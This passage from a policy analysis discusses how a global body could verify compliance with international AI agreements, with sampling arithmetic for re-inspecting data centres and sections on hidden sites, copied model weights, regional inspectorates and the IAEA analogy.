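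Records of training runs are much harder to verify. Inspectors could take one of the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training, repeat the next stretch of training with the same data and code on machines they trusted, and compare the result with the next saved copy. Baker and colleagues say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that this method still needs tests that can detect data and code designed to fool a partial repeat. Someone would also have to build the trusted machines.

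A second method is to estimate how much computing a site could have done and subtract the amount accounted for in its records. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they average 40% of full speed, the total is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If the records account for 2 × 10²⁵, the missing 1.1 × 10²⁵ would be enough to train a model presumed under EU law to carry systemic risk. But if inspectors know only that the average speed was between 30% and 50%, the missing amount could be from 0.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.9 × 10²⁵. At the top of that range, a secret run could be almost as large as the declared one. Baker and colleagues list better estimates of chip utilization and expected power draw among the open research problems.

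Engineers are also designing devices to collect better evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a schematic, untested design for a gateway that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world in a way both sides could trust. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) think that detecting a forbidden training run inside a known data centre would probably require chips that log their own activity.

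The methods that exist now are mostly the simple ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes on-site inspection as "currently deployable", but also as labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It cites an earlier judgement that the strictest audits, which combine short-notice visits with continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. According to Baker and colleagues, interviews and whistleblower programmes are closest to ready, although their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They expect that states could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

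At present, a global body could check regional reports on chips fairly well, but reports on training much less well. It would therefore make sense to reduce visits more for chips than for training.

### Forty sites and two false reports

Some arithmetic shows how much assurance the global body would give up by making fewer visits. Suppose a regional inspectorate reports that all 40 large data centres in its area comply, and two of those reports are false. The global body picks *n* sites at random and inspects them again. Its chance of picking at least one of the two is:

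1 − C(38,n)/C(40,n)

C(40,n) is the number of ways to choose *n* sites from all 40, and C(38,n) is the number of ways to choose them from the 38 with true reports. For ten sites, the fraction is (30 × 29)/(40 × 39), or about 56%, so the chance of picking at least one site with a false report is about 44%. The last column of the table assumes that a new inspection exposes a false report only half the time. All these figures are illustrative.

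| Sites inspected again | Chance of exposing a false report if inspection never fails | Chance if inspection works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 24% |
| 20 | 76% | 44% |
| 30 | 94% | 61% |
| 40 | 100% | 75% |

If inspecting a site always reveals a false report there, the global body can halve its visits and still have about a three-in-four chance of catching at least one of the regional body's two false reports. The last column is probably more realistic for training records. In that column, even inspecting every site leaves a 25% chance of missing both false reports, so better inspection methods may help more than extra visits.

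Repeating the inspections each year helps if the violation continues. If inspectors always detect a false report at a site they visit, a fresh random draw of ten sites each year would have about an 83% chance of exposing one within three years. That is useful for finding missing chips but less so for catching a secret training run, which might last only a few months. The global body should therefore spread its visits unpredictably over the year. As with nuclear containers, it must also randomly select the sites itself, after the regional body has filed its reports.

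The calculation gives every site equal weight, though a violation at the largest one could matter more than violations at ten small ones. A sensible rule would have the global body inspect the few largest sites every year and a random sample of the rest.

### Undeclared sites and copied models

The calculation also covers only the 40 declared sites. If the state has an undeclared site, inspectors have no chance of finding it this way, however many declared sites they visit.

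Undeclared chips are a real possibility. In work cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI located the data centres that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources, so a dedicated search would find more. Epoch also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

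A state could also hide a site. Wasil, Reed and colleagues mention building underground and pumping the waste heat into a large body of water. Some people have proposed placing data centres under the sea, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether anyone could do this at the scale needed to train the most advanced models.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will be the first part of an AI agreement to become unworkable as dangerous models need less computing power. But they also argue that if the global body tracked every new chip from the factory, it would need to search for hidden ones only when a state joined, because no more chips could reach secret sites afterwards. The global body should therefore compare a new member's first declaration with sales records, satellite images and electricity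 data before it reduces any visits.

The draft therefore needs an eighth clause that limits credit to declared sites and leaves the global body free to look for undeclared ones. The clause should also let the global body use information from governments and whistleblowers. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the UN Security Council had given it special powers.

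Inspections could also miss copied models. Suppose a developer trains a model at a declared site, records everything accurately and then takes a copy of the weights away on a disk. All 40 regional reports would be true, and every inspection would confirm them, but the developer could run the copy elsewhere on far fewer chips than training required. Gomes compares published weights to encryption software, which the United States tried and failed to restrict in the 1990s, and concludes that control has to focus on hardware. But hardware inspection won't find a copied model if it can run on a few ordinary machines. The global body could say only that the declared chips had done what the records claimed, much as the IAEA limits its finding to declared material in a state without an Additional Protocol.

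### Is regional credit worth having?

Supporters of regional credit can cite secrecy, cost and political acceptance. Secrecy is a strong argument for developers, who might prefer inspectors subject to courts they know and would certainly prefer that fewer people see their designs. Regional credit would reduce the risk of a leak but not remove it, because the global body would still take its own measurements. Inspectors from a neighbouring country may also come from a competing industry, as Argentine nuclear engineers do when they visit Brazil. Better tools, such as the confidential checks that Baker and colleagues propose, would do more to protect secrets.

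Cost is a weaker reason for regional inspection than it looks. Baker's rough calculations in 2023 suggested that direct inspection costs for large-scale AI training would be similar to or lower than what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. If so, the global body could probably afford to inspect every large site itself. The estimate may be too low, because data centres have grown a great deal since then and Baker assumed that chips would have built-in monitoring features. But regional inspection costs money too, and much of what Euratom and the IAEA saved in the 1990s came from no longer duplicating each other's work.

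The best reason for regional credit is political acceptance. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that regional authorities would keep rich countries from controlling verification alone. Governments that would refuse foreign inspectors altogether might accept them alongside their own. Baker's history of nuclear inspection offers some support, since all the strongest systems grew out of weaker ones that had gotten governments used to inspection. A regional scheme could be the weaker system while the global body trained its staff.

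The main danger is collusion. Governments that have invested together in an AI company could lose money and prestige if their own inspectors exposed a violation, and each could convince itself that the violation was minor. The global body could respond by re-inspecting more sites where a regional body has few members. In the example above, it might re-inspect 30 of the 40 sites for a two-country inspectorate and 20 for one with ten members. Adjusting for membership would not help if all ten members followed the lead of a powerful one.

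Credit could also lead several friendly governments to form an inspectorate simply to qualify for fewer visits. A probation period would discourage this, because the global body would not reduce its visits until it had compared, say, two years of regional reports with its own results. Even an honest regional body might clear a site that the global body could not verify, and the government would then quote whichever finding it preferred. The rule should therefore state that only the global body's finding counts as evidence of compliance with the global agreement.

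Relying only on members' own reports has a poor record. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection system, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of the convention until defectors revealed the work. Outsiders who relied only on a regional inspectorate could be in a similar position.

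### Certifying states instead of inspecting companies

Some researchers would have the global body assess governments, which would regulate companies themselves. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) describes a proposal by Trager and others for an organisation that would certify whether a jurisdiction meets international standards. Each state would set up its own regulator. Certified states would put up trade barriers against uncertified states and against products whose supply chains included AI from them. Trager and others think this would expose fewer industrial secrets than international inspections would. The organisation could also monitor AI for governments that had not yet set up their own monitoring.

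A regional body could fit easily into this scheme, because the EU could apply for certification as one jurisdiction. But certification is much closer to delegation than the nuclear agreements are. An assessor can confirm that a regulator has good laws, enough staff and the power to enter data centres, yet miss that two of its 40 reports are false. Certification would work better as a test that an inspectorate must pass before it earns any credit, followed by random inspections. The threat of trade barriers would give the rule a penalty it otherwise lacks, though a country with a very large market could retaliate.

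Baker is sceptical of regional bodies for a different reason. Several treaties that ban nuclear weapons from a region set up organisations to help carry them out, mainly by exchanging reports and asking for clarification. Baker points out that the IAEA already has the authority to do everything these organisations do, so they "at most add redundancy and regional legitimacy". This fairly describes OPANAL, the Latin American body, which left special inspections to the IAEA. It fits Euratom less well, because Euratom can punish companies and the IAEA can't. Redundancy also has some value when the second inspectorate takes real measurements, since it may catch the first one's mistakes.

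### Does the IAEA comparison hold?

Many critics reject the IAEA as a model for AI, which would also undermine rules borrowed from its regional agreements. Their most serious objection, made in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), is that nuclear verification works because trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards, while nobody has a comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour before it happens. The entry rule avoids part of this difficulty by concentrating on chips, buildings and computing power, which are physical, but it leaves open whether a model is dangerous. Baker and colleagues accept that even a perfectly verified limit on computing power would need separate research to show that it reduced the risk.

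The review by Maas and Villalobos collects several other objections. Stewart thinks AI governance can learn more from the IAEA's advisory missions, which assess how well prepared a country's regulators are, than from its safeguards. That would support certifying states. Drexel and Depp doubt that governments could ever agree on such intense oversight, even if the technology worked. Kaushik and Korda compare indiscriminate regulation of AI to regulating the concept of nuclear fission. Their criticism applies less to a rule that covers only very large data centres.

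Sepasspour and Law point to the IAEA's slow growth. The Additional Protocol came forty years after the agency opened, and its arrangements with Euratom also took decades to settle. AI developers release new models every few months, so governments would have to write the terms for crediting regional inspections before the inspectorates had much of a record to judge.

The nuclear danger was also clearer when the IAEA began than the danger from AI is now. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that critics contrast the response to Hiroshima with today's disagreement over the risks of AI. Governments that disagree about the danger will probably disagree about how much inspection it justifies.

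Enforcement would remain a problem even with a well-written rule. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that the IAEA can report a violation but depends on the Security Council and powerful states to act on it. The body that oversees the chemical weapons ban has the same weakness. It suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia supported Syria and the Security Council blocked stricter measures. The United States and China, which are among the states with the most AI to inspect, can both veto Security Council action. If random inspections caught one of them with a false report, the global body could cancel that state's regional credit, but it could send more inspectors only if the government let them in.
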